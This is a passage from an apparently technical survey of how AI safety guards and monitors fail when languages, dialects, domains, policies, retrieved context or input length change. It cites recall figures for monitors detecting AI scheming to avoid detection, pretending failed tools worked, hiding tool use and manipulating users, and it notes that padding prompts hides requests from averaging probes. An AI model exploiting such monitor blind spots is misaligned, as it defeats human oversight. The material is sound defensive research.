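| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 33.3 (Llama 2) | 83.3 (Starling) | 50.0 |
| HarmBench-Llama | 70.6 (Llama 2) | 100.0 (Qwen) | 29.4 |
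| HarmBench-Mistral | 80.0 (Llama 2) | 100.0 (Qwen) | 20.0 |
| MD-Judge | 55.6 (Llama 2) | 92.6 (Zephyr) | 37.0 |
| WildGuard | 80.0 (Llama 2) | 94.5 (Zephyr) | 14.5 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that some guards were trained on answers from too few models. The two Aegis guards learned from Mistral's answers, whereas WildGuard and the two HarmBench classifiers learned from those of a wider range of models. The Aegis scores fit this explanation, since both guards did best on Zephyr, Starling and OpenChat, which are all built on Mistral. Llama Guard fits less well, because Meta trained it on answers from its own Llama models, yet it did worst on Llama 2. The HarmBench classifiers also had an advantage, because the test answers came from the set that their developers had used for validation.

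F1 also depends on the share of answers that are harmful, which further complicates the comparison. A guard that catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones has an F1 score of 90 if half the answers are harmful, but only 64 if a tenth are. Llama 2 refuses readily, so probably few of its answers were harmful. That alone could explain why eight of the nine guards scored lowest on it. The effect is larger for guards that raise many false alarms, so it may also explain some of the differences between guards. An operator who changes the protected model should therefore measure the false negative and false positive rates separately on the new model's answers.

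### False alarms on dialect

Moderation software had trouble with dialect before today's guards existed. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) cite Sap and colleagues (2019), among others, for the finding that such software systematically flags African American Vernacular English as offensive. A shortage of training examples in the dialect probably contributes. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), African American Language makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, partly because filters remove it disproportionately.

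Kim and colleagues tested three text filters for image generators. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts from Standard American English into five dialects. The table covers two of the filters, NSFW-T (a small fine-tuned encoder) and OpenAI's Moderation API.

| English dialect | NSFW-T: harmless flagged | NSFW-T: harmful caught | OpenAI: harmful caught |
|---|---|---|---|
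| Standard American | 15.6% | 71.6% | 30.0% |
| African American Vernacular | 32.4% | 88.1% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 76.1% | 28.2% |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 21.3% | 74.1% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 69.4% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 73.2% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T flagged harmless prompts two to three times as often in African American and Chicano English as in the standard versions. OpenAI's filter hardly ever flagged a harmless prompt in any dialect, but it missed slightly more of the harmful prompts when they were in dialect. LatentGuard caught 52% of the harmful prompts in African American English and 37% of the standard versions. Kim and colleagues call this increase over-flagging, although flagging a harmful prompt is correct. LatentGuard did also flag more harmless prompts, with its false positive rate rising from 3.8% to 8.1%.

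As a control, Kim and colleagues added typos to the standard prompts until they differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did, as measured by embedding similarity. The typos changed NSFW-T's false positive rate by less than half a point, so unfamiliar spelling alone does not explain its false alarms. Spelling explains more of the drop in the OpenAI filter's recall, which fell by 4.6 points on harmful prompts in Jamaican English and by 2.8 points on those with equivalent typos.

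No native speakers wrote or checked the dialect prompts, and the rewriting often also made them more casual. In one harmless prompt, a boy's skateboard jump became "a sick jump trick and stuff", and NSFW-T's score rose from 0.05 to 0.92. The dialect, the slang or both could have caused the increase. The Chicano English result is the least certain because its harmless prompts were barely more similar to their originals (0.61) than two different prompts from the same category were to each other (0.56). However, when another model translated the dialect prompts back into standard English, automatic checks found almost no change in meaning or toxicity.

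Retraining with even a few dialect examples may help. When Kim and colleagues trained a classifier only on standard English, its false positive rates on dialect and standard prompts differed by an average of 11.5 percentage points. With 1% dialect text in the training data, roughly 40 prompts, the difference fell to about 0.1 points. But the task may have been easy, because all the harmful prompts came from one collection and all the harmless ones from another. Accuracies close to 100% suggest that the classifiers could recognise which collection a prompt came from.

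Dialects of other languages can also cause classifiers to miss harmful prompts. The OpenAI filter caught 31.9% of harmful prompts in Standard German and 24.1% in Bavarian, and its recall was 2.5 points lower in Egyptian Arabic than in Modern Standard Arabic. False alarms did not change noticeably in either language.

### The same content in another language

Chua and colleagues' test set, RabakBench, shows how newer guards handle four languages of Singapore. It contains 1,341 Singlish texts, based partly on comments from local web forums, and machine translations of them into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Three language models labelled the Singlish texts by majority vote, and the translations kept those labels. The table gives F1 scores for seven of the 13 guards.

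| Guard | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 |
| Perspective | 37.8 | 50.5 | 24.3 | 1.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 54.8 | 53.1 | 52.8 | 46.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 |
| WildGuard | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 |

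Some guards stop working when the language changes. WildGuard does well on Singlish but detects almost nothing when the same content is in Tamil. The two newest guards in the table, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, perform much more evenly across languages.

Their high scores are less impressive than they look, because 76.6% of the texts are harmful. A guard that flagged everything would have an F1 score of about 87, higher than any in the table. Llama Guard 4's improvement in Tamil could therefore mean that it recognises more harm or that it flags more text of any kind. F1 alone can't show how often these guards flag harmless Singlish. The test is also unfair to some guards, because about a fifth of the texts came from an automated search for mistakes by five existing guards, including Llama Guard 3 and Amazon's.

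*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) used more careful translations and found smaller losses. It translated 600 pairs of prompts and answers from English benchmarks into seven Southeast Asian languages, and fluent speakers corrected the translations. For prompts, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall, was 5.7 points lower on average than in English. Qwen3Guard 8B lost 3.5 points (94.1 to 90.6) and Llama Guard 4 lost 8 (92.6 to 84.6). Tamil and Burmese were the hardest languages.

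Guards can also learn to treat an unfamiliar script as a sign of harm. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a multilingual guard, describes this shortcut and a set of training data designed to remove it. Testing a guard on harmless controls in each language would reveal the shortcut.

### When language is not the only change

Another large drop comes from a shared task at PAN 2026, in which research teams tested their systems on the same data. The systems had to label a model's written reasoning safe or unsafe, given the reasoning and the user's query. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) reports the following macro F1 scores.

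| System | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees with 28 text features | 0.502 | 0.362 |
| Search for refusal phrases | 0.624 | 0.350 |
| Classifier based on word frequencies | 0.793 | 0.500 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.834 | 0.448 |
| Five language models together | – | 0.551 |
| Query and refusal checked separately | – | 0.640 |
| Several signals combined | – | 0.660 |

XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder that Condrey fine-tuned for the task, fell from 0.834 in validation to 0.448 in the test. Random guessing would score about 0.5 if the two labels were equally common. Two of the simpler systems had lower test scores than XLM-RoBERTa, although Condrey writes that the system with the best validation score had the worst test score. But the drop did grow with the validation score, from 0.14 for the decision trees to 0.39 for XLM-RoBERTa.

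The poor results can't be attributed to language alone, because the training and test texts also differed in length. The training texts were in one language, with 40 to 56 reasoning steps and 8,000 to 12,000 characters. The test texts were in more than 15 languages and averaged five steps and 424 characters. To separate the effects of language and length, Condrey would have needed short texts in the training language and long texts in the others.

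In the replacement, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether the user's query was harmful, instead of judging the reasoning directly. A program then searched the reasoning for refusals, using more than 100 patterns in 22 languages. The system labelled the reasoning unsafe only if the query was harmful and the program found no refusal. This raised the score to 0.640. The final system added the verdicts of other language models and labelled the reasoning unsafe if any signal indicated that it was. It scored 0.660 and placed third among seven teams, behind a winning score of 0.75.

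The search for refusals had scored only 0.350 on its own, so judging the query was essential. The rule passes a harmful answer if the question is harmless or the answer contains a refusal phrase. It also wrongly flagged harmless questions that were phrased like attacks. The replacement relied on a far more capable model than XLM-RoBERTa, so the improvement may be due as much to that model as to splitting the problem in two.

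### Local norms and rules

Even a perfect translation can have the wrong label if standards differ between countries. Tasawong and colleagues asked annotators from Southeast Asia to label requests for content that promotes things people should not do in their country. The annotators disagreed more about these requests than about general topics. For example, some Thai annotators considered criticism of the royal family safe and others unsafe. Requests and answers without a clear majority received a third label, "sensitive".

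On these requests, the guards scored about 36 points lower than on the general ones, in both English and the local languages, so language is unlikely to be the main cause. A lack of local knowledge is more plausible. But the scoring probably exaggerates the loss. Tasawong and colleagues counted sensitive requests as safe, which made harmful items rarer, and the area under the precision-recall curve tends to fall when harmful items are rarer. They counted sensitive answers as harmful, and the loss on answers was only 21 points.

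They also tried telling general-purpose models to consider the country's norms. This raised the score on requests in the local languages by 7.3 points for SEA-LION, a version of Google's Gemma trained extensively on Southeast Asian text. It lowered the score by 1.5 points for GPT-4o and 2.7 for Llama 3.3 70B. The instruction seems to help only a model whose training already covered the norms.

*BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes its standards from 17 laws, drafts and official guidelines on AI. Language models extracted rules from each document and wrote test queries in its language. French and Canadian French have separate rules. Some queries break a rule openly, and others hide the violation in a professional or bureaucratic inquiry with local details. Qwen3Guard 8B caught 44% of the open violations and 4% of the hidden ones, while gpt-oss-safeguard-20B caught 94% and 72%.

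The comparison favours gpt-oss-safeguard, because it received the relevant rule with each query and Qwen3Guard did not. A guard with a fixed policy may apply it correctly and still fail this test. The hidden violations differ from the open ones in both style and local detail, so the drop has more than one possible cause. Some labels are also doubtful, since the people who checked a sample agreed with them only 81.6% of the time.

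Zhao and colleagues trained their own guard, BabelGuard-7B, on data from the same process. When the rule was included in its input, it caught 97% of the hidden violations but also flagged 19% of the harmless queries written the same way. With the same information, gpt-oss-safeguard flagged almost none of these harmless queries.

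## Change of domain, task and surrounding text

Rules differ between lines of work as well as between countries. Suppose the bank opens its assistant to its own staff. A programmer who asks "How do I kill a child process?" wants to stop a running program, but a guard trained on chat may have learned to associate those words with violence. A compliance officer asks how money launderers split up payments, which is part of the job but would look odd from a customer. A lawyer pastes in a fifty-page contract with a one-line question at the end. Vocabulary, rules and form have all changed, so the bank faces covariate shift and concept shift at once.

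### From social media to chatbots

When chatbots became popular, classifiers for toxic language had to work in a new domain, because most of their training data came from social media. To measure how well they worked there, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023, *ToxicChat*) collected 10,166 prompts that people had sent to a public demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, in March and April 2023. People on social media mostly state opinions, but these users asked questions and gave instructions, and a toxic prompt could read like a friendly request.

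OpenAI's moderation service detected 11.7% of the toxic prompts, and Perspective detected 2.7%. HateBERT, an encoder adapted to abusive language, detected 77.3%, but only 6.3% of the prompts it flagged were toxic. Flagging prompts at random would have been more precise, since about 7% of the collection was toxic.

Perspective's scores still separated many toxic prompts from harmless ones. Lin and colleagues used them to reduce their labelling work by treating every prompt that scored below about 0.04 as harmless. In a trial, this discarded only 1 of 48 toxic prompts. The 2.7% recall was measured at the recommended threshold of 0.7, so much of the loss came from a threshold that did not suit the new text.

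The researchers trained the same encoder, RoBERTa, on several datasets and tested each version on the chatbot prompts. Training on six older datasets combined gave an F1 score of 42.7, while training on half of ToxicChat, roughly 5,000 prompts, gave 72.1. The most useful older dataset was ConvAbuse, which contains abuse directed at conversational systems. It scored 51.6 on its own, higher than all six together, although its results varied widely between training runs. Training on data that resembled the test prompts seems to have helped more than adding data. But the older datasets may also define toxicity differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of vocabulary and form.

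### Rules taken from professional policies

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GuardSet-X*, tested guards in eight domains: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, programming, cybersecurity, and general regulation such as the EU AI Act. (Their dataset also goes by the name Poly-Guard, but it is not PolyGuard, a multilingual guard.) They built it in three steps:

1. A language-model agent searched websites and collected more than 150 policy documents, including the rules of bar associations, the conduct guidelines of technology companies and government reports on AI in finance.
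2. GPT-4o extracted rules from the documents, merged similar ones and sorted them, which produced over 1,000 rules in more than 400 categories.
3. Language models with little safety training wrote texts that break each rule. Further prompting turned these into harmless texts on the same topics.

The result is over 100,000 statements, questions, instructions and conversations. Each harmful text and its harmless version work like a contrast set. However, the labels depend on the models having followed their instructions, and most of the policies come from Western institutions and global platforms.

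The table gives F1 scores for eight of the 19 guards. About half of the texts are harmful, so a guard that flagged everything would score 67 and one that flagged half of the texts at random would score 50.

| Guard | Messaging | Finance | Law | Education | Programming | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 61.2 | 49.6 | 44.2 | 28.6 | 13.8 | 81.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.1 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 33.5 | 39.0 | 83.5 |
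| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.7 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| Azure Content Safety | 20.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| WildGuard | 76.0 | 86.5 | 76.4 | 69.4 | 55.0 | 80.2 |
| MD-Judge 2 | 73.7 | 76.9 | 65.6 | 77.9 | 56.5 | 89.1 |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 71.1 | 90.4 | 80.2 | 80.0 | 63.8 | 85.0 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 76.8 | 85.9 | 71.0 | 62.9 | 49.0 | 83.9 |

A guard's good score in one domain is a poor predictor of its score in another. Llama Guard 3 8B scores 81.6 on cybersecurity and 13.8 on programming, although both involve computers. Programming was the hardest domain in the table for most of the stronger guards, and none of the 19 guards reached 67 on it, the score a classifier would get by flagging everything.

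Kang and colleagues also report recall, which makes it possible to estimate false alarms. With an F1 score $F$, recall $r$ and equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, the precision $p$ and the false positive rate $f$ are

$$p = \frac{F r}{2r - F}, \qquad f = \frac{r(1-p)}{p}$$

Granite Guardian 3B caught 86% of the harmful finance texts and, by this calculation, flagged only about 4% of the harmless ones, so its high score reflects an ability to tell the two apart. Llama Guard 2 had the highest recall on law, 86.6%, but its F1 score of 62.2 implies that it also flagged about 92% of the harmless texts. Meta's list of hazards includes specialised legal advice, so the guard may have been applying a rule that the bar associations do not have.

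The calculation also casts doubt on Kang and colleagues' conclusion that small guards can match large ones. They cite the higher average F1 score of Llama Guard 3 1B (48.5, against 42.3 for the 8B version), but the smaller model's precision works out at 48 to 50% in every domain, no better than guessing.

Newer guards cover more kinds of harm. On Instagram's rules, the average F1 score rose from 29 for the first Llama Guard to 61 for the fourth. Some of this gain came from misinformation, where the score rose from 5 to 69. On hate speech, which the older versions already handled well, the score fell from 78 for the third version to 73 for the fourth.

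### The same text under another policy

A guard can do badly on GuardSet-X because it fails to recognise a violation or because it enforces different rules. Researchers can separate these causes by keeping the text fixed and changing the policy. *AdaGuard* gives an example in which an agent receives a request, calls a tool and makes a delivery. One policy permits this and another forbids it, so the correct label for the same record depends on the policy. A small difference in a rule can also change the label. If a tool call fails, the agent has broken a rule against attempting the operation but not one against completing it.

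The paper's test set has 1,000 cases with policies of 1 to 100 rules. Qwen3Guard 8B, which was trained on a fixed set of categories, classified 58.9% of them correctly and caught 26.2% of the violations. DynaGuard 8B, which was trained to apply whatever rules it receives, classified 64.1% correctly, and the 4-billion-parameter version of AdaGuard classified 89.3% correctly. But on DynaBench, a test set from DynaGuard's developers, DynaGuard scored 80.1% and AdaGuard 71.8%. Even guards that take the policy as input seem to do best on the kind of case they were trained on.

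Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested more directly whether guards use the rules. They took texts that break a written policy and deleted only the broken rule, which makes the texts permissible. The verdict correctly changed to "safe" in 64% of cases for Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, and in 82% for a version of that model that reasoned first. The figure for DynaGuard 8B was only 36%, although its developers had trained it for this task. It apparently flagged many texts because they looked harmful in general. Qwen3-4B's 64% is weaker evidence of rule use than it looks, because the model's F1 score with the full policy was only 26.9, and a model that calls most texts safe will often be right once the broken rule is gone.

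When Li and colleagues rearranged the policies in GuardSet-X, DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%, although the order should make no difference. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B stayed at about 77%, but took almost ten seconds per text, compared with a quarter of a second for the ordinary version.

Li and colleagues' own guard, LPG, is designed to keep the benefit of reasoning without the delay. It replaces the written reasoning with ten vectors, which it computes before giving a verdict and the number of the broken rule. They also paired the training texts with varied lists of rules so that the model could not memorise the order of the rules. LPG scored 96.9% on GuardSet-X, but they had trained it on other examples from that dataset. On a version of DynaBench with shuffled and deleted rules, it scored 72.2%, barely above DynaGuard's 71.8%.

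Li and colleagues also conclude that guards with fixed categories do badly when the rules change, but fixed categories alone don't explain the poor scores on PolicyGuardBench, which covers the actions of web agents. ShieldGemma 9B had an F1 score of 34.7 and Llama Guard 3 8B scored 59.5. GuardReasoner 8B, which Li and colleagues place in the same group, scored 77.6, almost the same as LPG's 77.9.

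### Failures that nobody foresaw

A written policy helps only with problems that someone has thought of. Published guards are hard to test on unforeseen problems because their training data is so extensive. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own guards on 85,164 labelled conversations that exclude certain known failures, then tested them on seven kinds of excluded failure. In four, the whole situation is unfamiliar, for example because the assistant uses tools. In the other three, the user's messages are of a familiar kind but the assistant's final answer goes wrong in a new way. A language model checked samples to confirm that each failure was present in its test set and absent from the training data.

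They also added two detectors of unfamiliar text. One uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts each token. Feng and colleagues trained a language model on safe conversations, so text unlike those conversations gets a high perplexity. The other uses the guard's activations. It calculates the average activation vector $\mu$ of safe training conversations and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the activations vary. The Mahalanobis distance of a new conversation with activations $h$ is then

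$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}$$

A detector's score is large when the activations differ from the average in ways that are rare among safe conversations. The combined score is the guard's own score plus a multiple $\lambda$ of the detectors' average score. Feng and colleagues chose the largest $\lambda$ that did not reduce recall on familiar harm, so the unfamiliar failures did not affect this choice.

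The table shows recall for a guard built on Gemma 2 9B, with thresholds that flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Failure | Guard alone | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of harm | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Pretending that a missing or failed tool worked | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
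| Scheming to avoid detection | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |

Feng and colleagues report that the detectors raised average recall from 38.8% to 45.7%. Those averages include the familiar harm in the top row. For the seven unfamiliar failures alone, average recall rose from 31.3% to 39.2%. The detectors hardly helped with tools and insecure code. Perplexity is an average over the whole conversation, and a lie about a tool may take up only a few tokens.

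Unfamiliar text is often harmless, so the benchmark includes safe conversations translated into Swahili as a control. The guard alone flagged none of them, but the guard with both detectors flagged 97.8%. Most of these false alarms came from the Mahalanobis detector. With that detector alone, the rate was 98.4%, but it fell to 7.6% after Feng and colleagues added 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's data, and recall stayed the same. This remedy is easy to apply for a language the operator expects, but other unfamiliar kinds of text would need their own examples. With only the perplexity detector and no added Swahili examples, the guard flagged 10.9% of the Swahili conversations. Its average recall on the seven failures was still 36.3%, well over half of the total gain.

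A larger guard is an alternative, but it needs more compute. In the Qwen2.5 family, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard combined with the best detectors did at least as well as a 32-billion-parameter guard without a detector. More varied training data did not reliably help. For some failures, such as scheming, guards trained on the other six of the seven failures became clearly better at recognising the one left out. For most failures, they caught about as much as the combined catches of several guards that had each trained on one extra failure.

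### Harmless text around the request

Surrounding text can help a guard if it shows what the user wants. On programming topics in GuardSet-X, 12 of 14 guards had higher F1 scores for conversations than for single messages, and on cybersecurity topics 13 of 14 did. Adding the chatbot's answer does not always help, though. When Lin and colleagues gave their classifier the answer as well as the prompt, its F1 score rose only from 72.1 to 72.6.

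Many applications also add text that the user did not write. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents and puts the best matches into the prompt. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether harmless documents change a guard's verdict. The researchers added the five most relevant of 27.9 million Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful requests. The three most recent 8- to 12-billion-parameter Llama Guards and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models judged each request with and without the passages.

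On average, the guards changed 10.9% of their verdicts, and 72% of the changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, changing its verdict on 24% of the requests. About 90% of those changes were from right to wrong, so its miss rate rose by roughly 19 percentage points.

The retrieved documents seem to make everything look safer to the guards. She and colleagues repeated the test with 1,569 harmless requests that guards tend to block by mistake. Adding documents changed about 14% of the guards' verdicts, and two-thirds of those changes corrected a false alarm. A tester who used only harmless requests might conclude that retrieved documents improve a guard.

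Adding one passage caused most of the changes, and adding ten caused only a few more. Random passages had a smaller effect than relevant ones on three of the five guards and a larger effect on the other two. Some of the changes may not be due to the passages, because the software also wrapped each request in a template with instructions to answer a question from documents. Testing the template without any passages would show how much of the effect it causes.

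The passages also changed the verdicts of output guards. She et al. kept the answer the same and added the passages only to the request shown to the guard with it. This changed 8.4% of verdicts on average and 15% for gpt-oss-20B. The answers had no labels, so the researchers read 150 whose verdicts had changed and found that 64% of the changes were for the worse.

They tried two simple remedies. Asking gpt-oss-120B to reason longer reduced the share of changed verdicts by only 0.5 percentage points for requests and 1.5 for answers. Telling the guards to ignore retrieved documents made three of the five more stable on requests, but for four of them, a larger share of the remaining changes were for the worse. An application that knows which text came from the user can avoid much of the problem by giving the input guard only that text. The application then needs a separate check for instructions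 hidden in the documents, as Claude Code has for web pages and files.

### Very long inputs

Five passages are short compared with the inputs that current models accept. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes for cyberattack requests on prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens, which they made by adding whole code repositories to short requests. The harmless prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. In the harmful ones, the request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

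The simplest probe, which averages a score over all tokens, is bound to struggle with such prompts. Suppose each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request scores 5 and every other token scores −1. On its own, the request has an average of 5. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is

$$\frac{100 \times 5 + 899{,}900 \times (-1)}{900{,}000} \approx -0.999$$

which is almost the same as for a prompt with no harmful request at all.

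Using the highest token score instead solves this problem but makes false alarms more likely on long texts. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold by chance, a message of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. For 900,000 tokens, the chance is $1-(1-10^{-6})^{900{,}000}$, or about 59%, if the tokens are independent.

Kramár and colleagues' preferred probe calculates a weighted average for every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest. This makes a single stray token less likely to cause an alarm, while a short harmful passage still stands out. The table compares this probe with other classifiers. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others. Unless marked otherwise, all the probes were trained only on short prompts.

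| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest token | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest run of ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
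| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |

The two probes at the top do reasonably well on short attacks but miss nearly all long ones, so a test on short prompts would not have revealed this weakness. A larger version of the highest-token probe missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. Prompted language models can also do poorly on long attacks; Flash Lite missed more than half of them.

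Training on long prompts worked about as well as changing how the probe combines its scores, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, mainly because the activations did not fit in the processors' memory. Small differences in the table mean little, because most of the percentages for long attacks are consistent with a set of 231 prompts, where the gap between the preferred probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash is only seven attacks. The added text was always code, so the results may not carry over to a long contract or medical record.

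## Testing on sources left out of training

The averaging probe that Kramár and colleagues tested did reasonably well until they gave it prompts far longer than those in its training data. Many developers never run such a test. They combine several labelled datasets, shuffle the texts, train on most of them and test on the rest. Cross-validation repeats this with a different part set aside each time, until every text has been used once for testing. Both methods measure how well a classifier handles more text from the same datasets, but an operator usually needs to know how it will handle text from other sources.

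### How a random split gives away the source

A random split puts texts from each dataset in both the training and test sets. When all of a dataset's texts have the same label, a classifier can therefore score well on them through the shortcut of recognising the dataset.

Fomin's collection shows how well a classifier can score by using the shortcut. It has about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, including jailbreaks, injected instructions, attempts to extract a password, office emails and ordinary questions. Suppose a classifier always recognises which dataset a prompt comes from, uses nothing else about the text, and scores the prompt by the share of harmful prompts in that dataset. Given the sizes and harmful shares of Fomin's datasets, it would have an accuracy of about 90% and an AUC of about 0.97. A high score on a random split of such a collection is therefore weak evidence that a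 classifier detects attacks.

### Leave-one-dataset-out

The remedy is to keep whole datasets out of training:

1. Choose one dataset and set all of it aside.
2. Train a new classifier on all the others.
3. Test that classifier on the dataset set aside.
4. Repeat until each dataset has been left out once.

For $K$ datasets $D_1, \dots, D_K$, which together form the collection $\mathcal{D}$, the result for dataset $i$ is

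$$\text{LODO}_i = M\big(f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i},\; D_i\big)$$

where $f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i}$ is the classifier trained without $D_i$ and $M$ is a measure such as accuracy.

The procedure comes from research on domain generalisation, which aims to train models that work on data from settings absent from their training, such as images from a new hospital. Fomin credits two sources from 2021, a paper by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz and the WILDS benchmark, and applies their approach to individual datasets of malicious prompts.

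Leaving out each dataset in turn requires training $K$ classifiers. Each takes minutes with simple probes, but fine-tuning a language model 17 times could be too expensive. The developer will eventually use a different classifier, normally one trained on all the datasets, so the results measure how well the training method generalizes to a new source.

### What happened to near-perfect scores

Fomin trained probes on the activations of four language models at the end of the user's message. One dataset had only 114 prompts, so Fomin merged it with a similar one, leaving 17 datasets to hold out in turn. The table compares the AUC in five-fold cross-validation with that on the left-out datasets.

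| Language model | Cross-validation | Left-out datasets | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The last gap is the figure Fomin reports, although the AUCs in that row differ by 16.9 points.) The four models score almost the same in cross-validation, where the smallest Qwen model ranks above Llama even though Llama does much better on left-out datasets.

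Part of the gap may come from how Fomin calculates the AUC. A dataset with only harmful prompts has no AUC of its own, so Fomin pools the scores of all 17 classifiers. If one classifier tends to give higher scores than another, the pooled AUC can fall even if each ranks its own texts well.

Accuracy on single datasets avoids this problem, though it depends on the fixed threshold of 0.5. Six datasets have official test sets, so Fomin could compare accuracy on new texts from a dataset included in training with accuracy when the whole dataset was left out. The results are for Llama-3.1-8B.

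| Dataset | Harmful share | Dataset in training | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks, hijacked instructions) | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks, role-play) | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (office emails) | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard (manipulated context) | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset (overridden instructions) | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

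The losses range from 1.2 to 25.4 points. The two columns use different samples of each dataset, and Deepset's test set has only 116 prompts, so small differences mean little. But large losses occur on datasets with both labels as well as on those with only one. Jayavibhav, where the loss was largest, is almost evenly split between harmful and harmless prompts.

The probe flagged 0.8% of new Enron emails when it had trained on others from that source and 17.4% when it had not, although all of them are harmless. Without Enron, most of the emails left in the training data contain attacks, so the probe may have learned to treat any email as probably malicious. A bank that added such a probe to its email assistant could block about one in six ordinary messages.

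High scores on left-out data also need scrutiny. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of instructions hidden in the output of an agent's tools, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. InjecAgent is the only dataset in the collection with tool calls, and it contains no harmless examples, so a probe could score 100% by flagging every tool call or 0% by flagging none. Without harmless tool calls for comparison, neither result shows whether a probe can detect an injection.

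Datasets of the same kind can also give very different results. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain plain harmful requests, but the Llama probe caught 90.8% of those in AdvBench and 42.8% of those in HarmBench. Fomin gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the pooled AUC. The interval is narrow because it is based on 105,000 prompts, but those prompts come from only 17 datasets, so performance on a new source is much more uncertain.

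### Finding the shortcuts

To check whether the datasets are easy to tell apart, Fomin trained another classifier to name the dataset each prompt came from. It was right for 96.6% of prompts, compared with about 14% for always guessing the largest dataset.

This classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts an activation vector into a much longer list of features, few of which are active at once. Researchers use these features because they are often easier to interpret than single activations. On average, 47 of the 131,072 features were active for each token. Accuracy was 89.1% when the activations themselves were used instead.

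Knowing that the datasets are recognisable does not reveal which features a guard relies on. Fomin therefore compared the weights of a probe trained on all datasets with the weights after leaving each one out. Let $w_j$ be the weight of feature $j$ in the full probe and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight without dataset $i$. The coefficient retention of the feature is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

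Suppose a probe learns from three datasets: office emails, jailbreaks and general questions. One of its features responds to email headers, and another responds to orders to ignore earlier instructions.

| Feature | Weight with all data | Without emails | Without jailbreaks | Without questions | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email header | −2.0 | −0.2 | −1.9 | −2.1 | 0.10 |
| "Ignore earlier instructions" | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 0.80 |

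The email feature keeps only a tenth of its weight when the office emails are missing, so its connection with harmlessness depends on that one dataset. Fomin classifies a feature as a shortcut if its retention is at most 0.5. By this rule, 14 (28%) of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B, and 22 of 50 (44%) were for Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, it would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7.

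Eight of Llama's 14 shortcuts were about as common in harmful prompts as in harmless ones. The other six were at least 1.5 times as common in harmful prompts. A developer who compared only how often each feature occurs in the two classes would probably have trusted those six.

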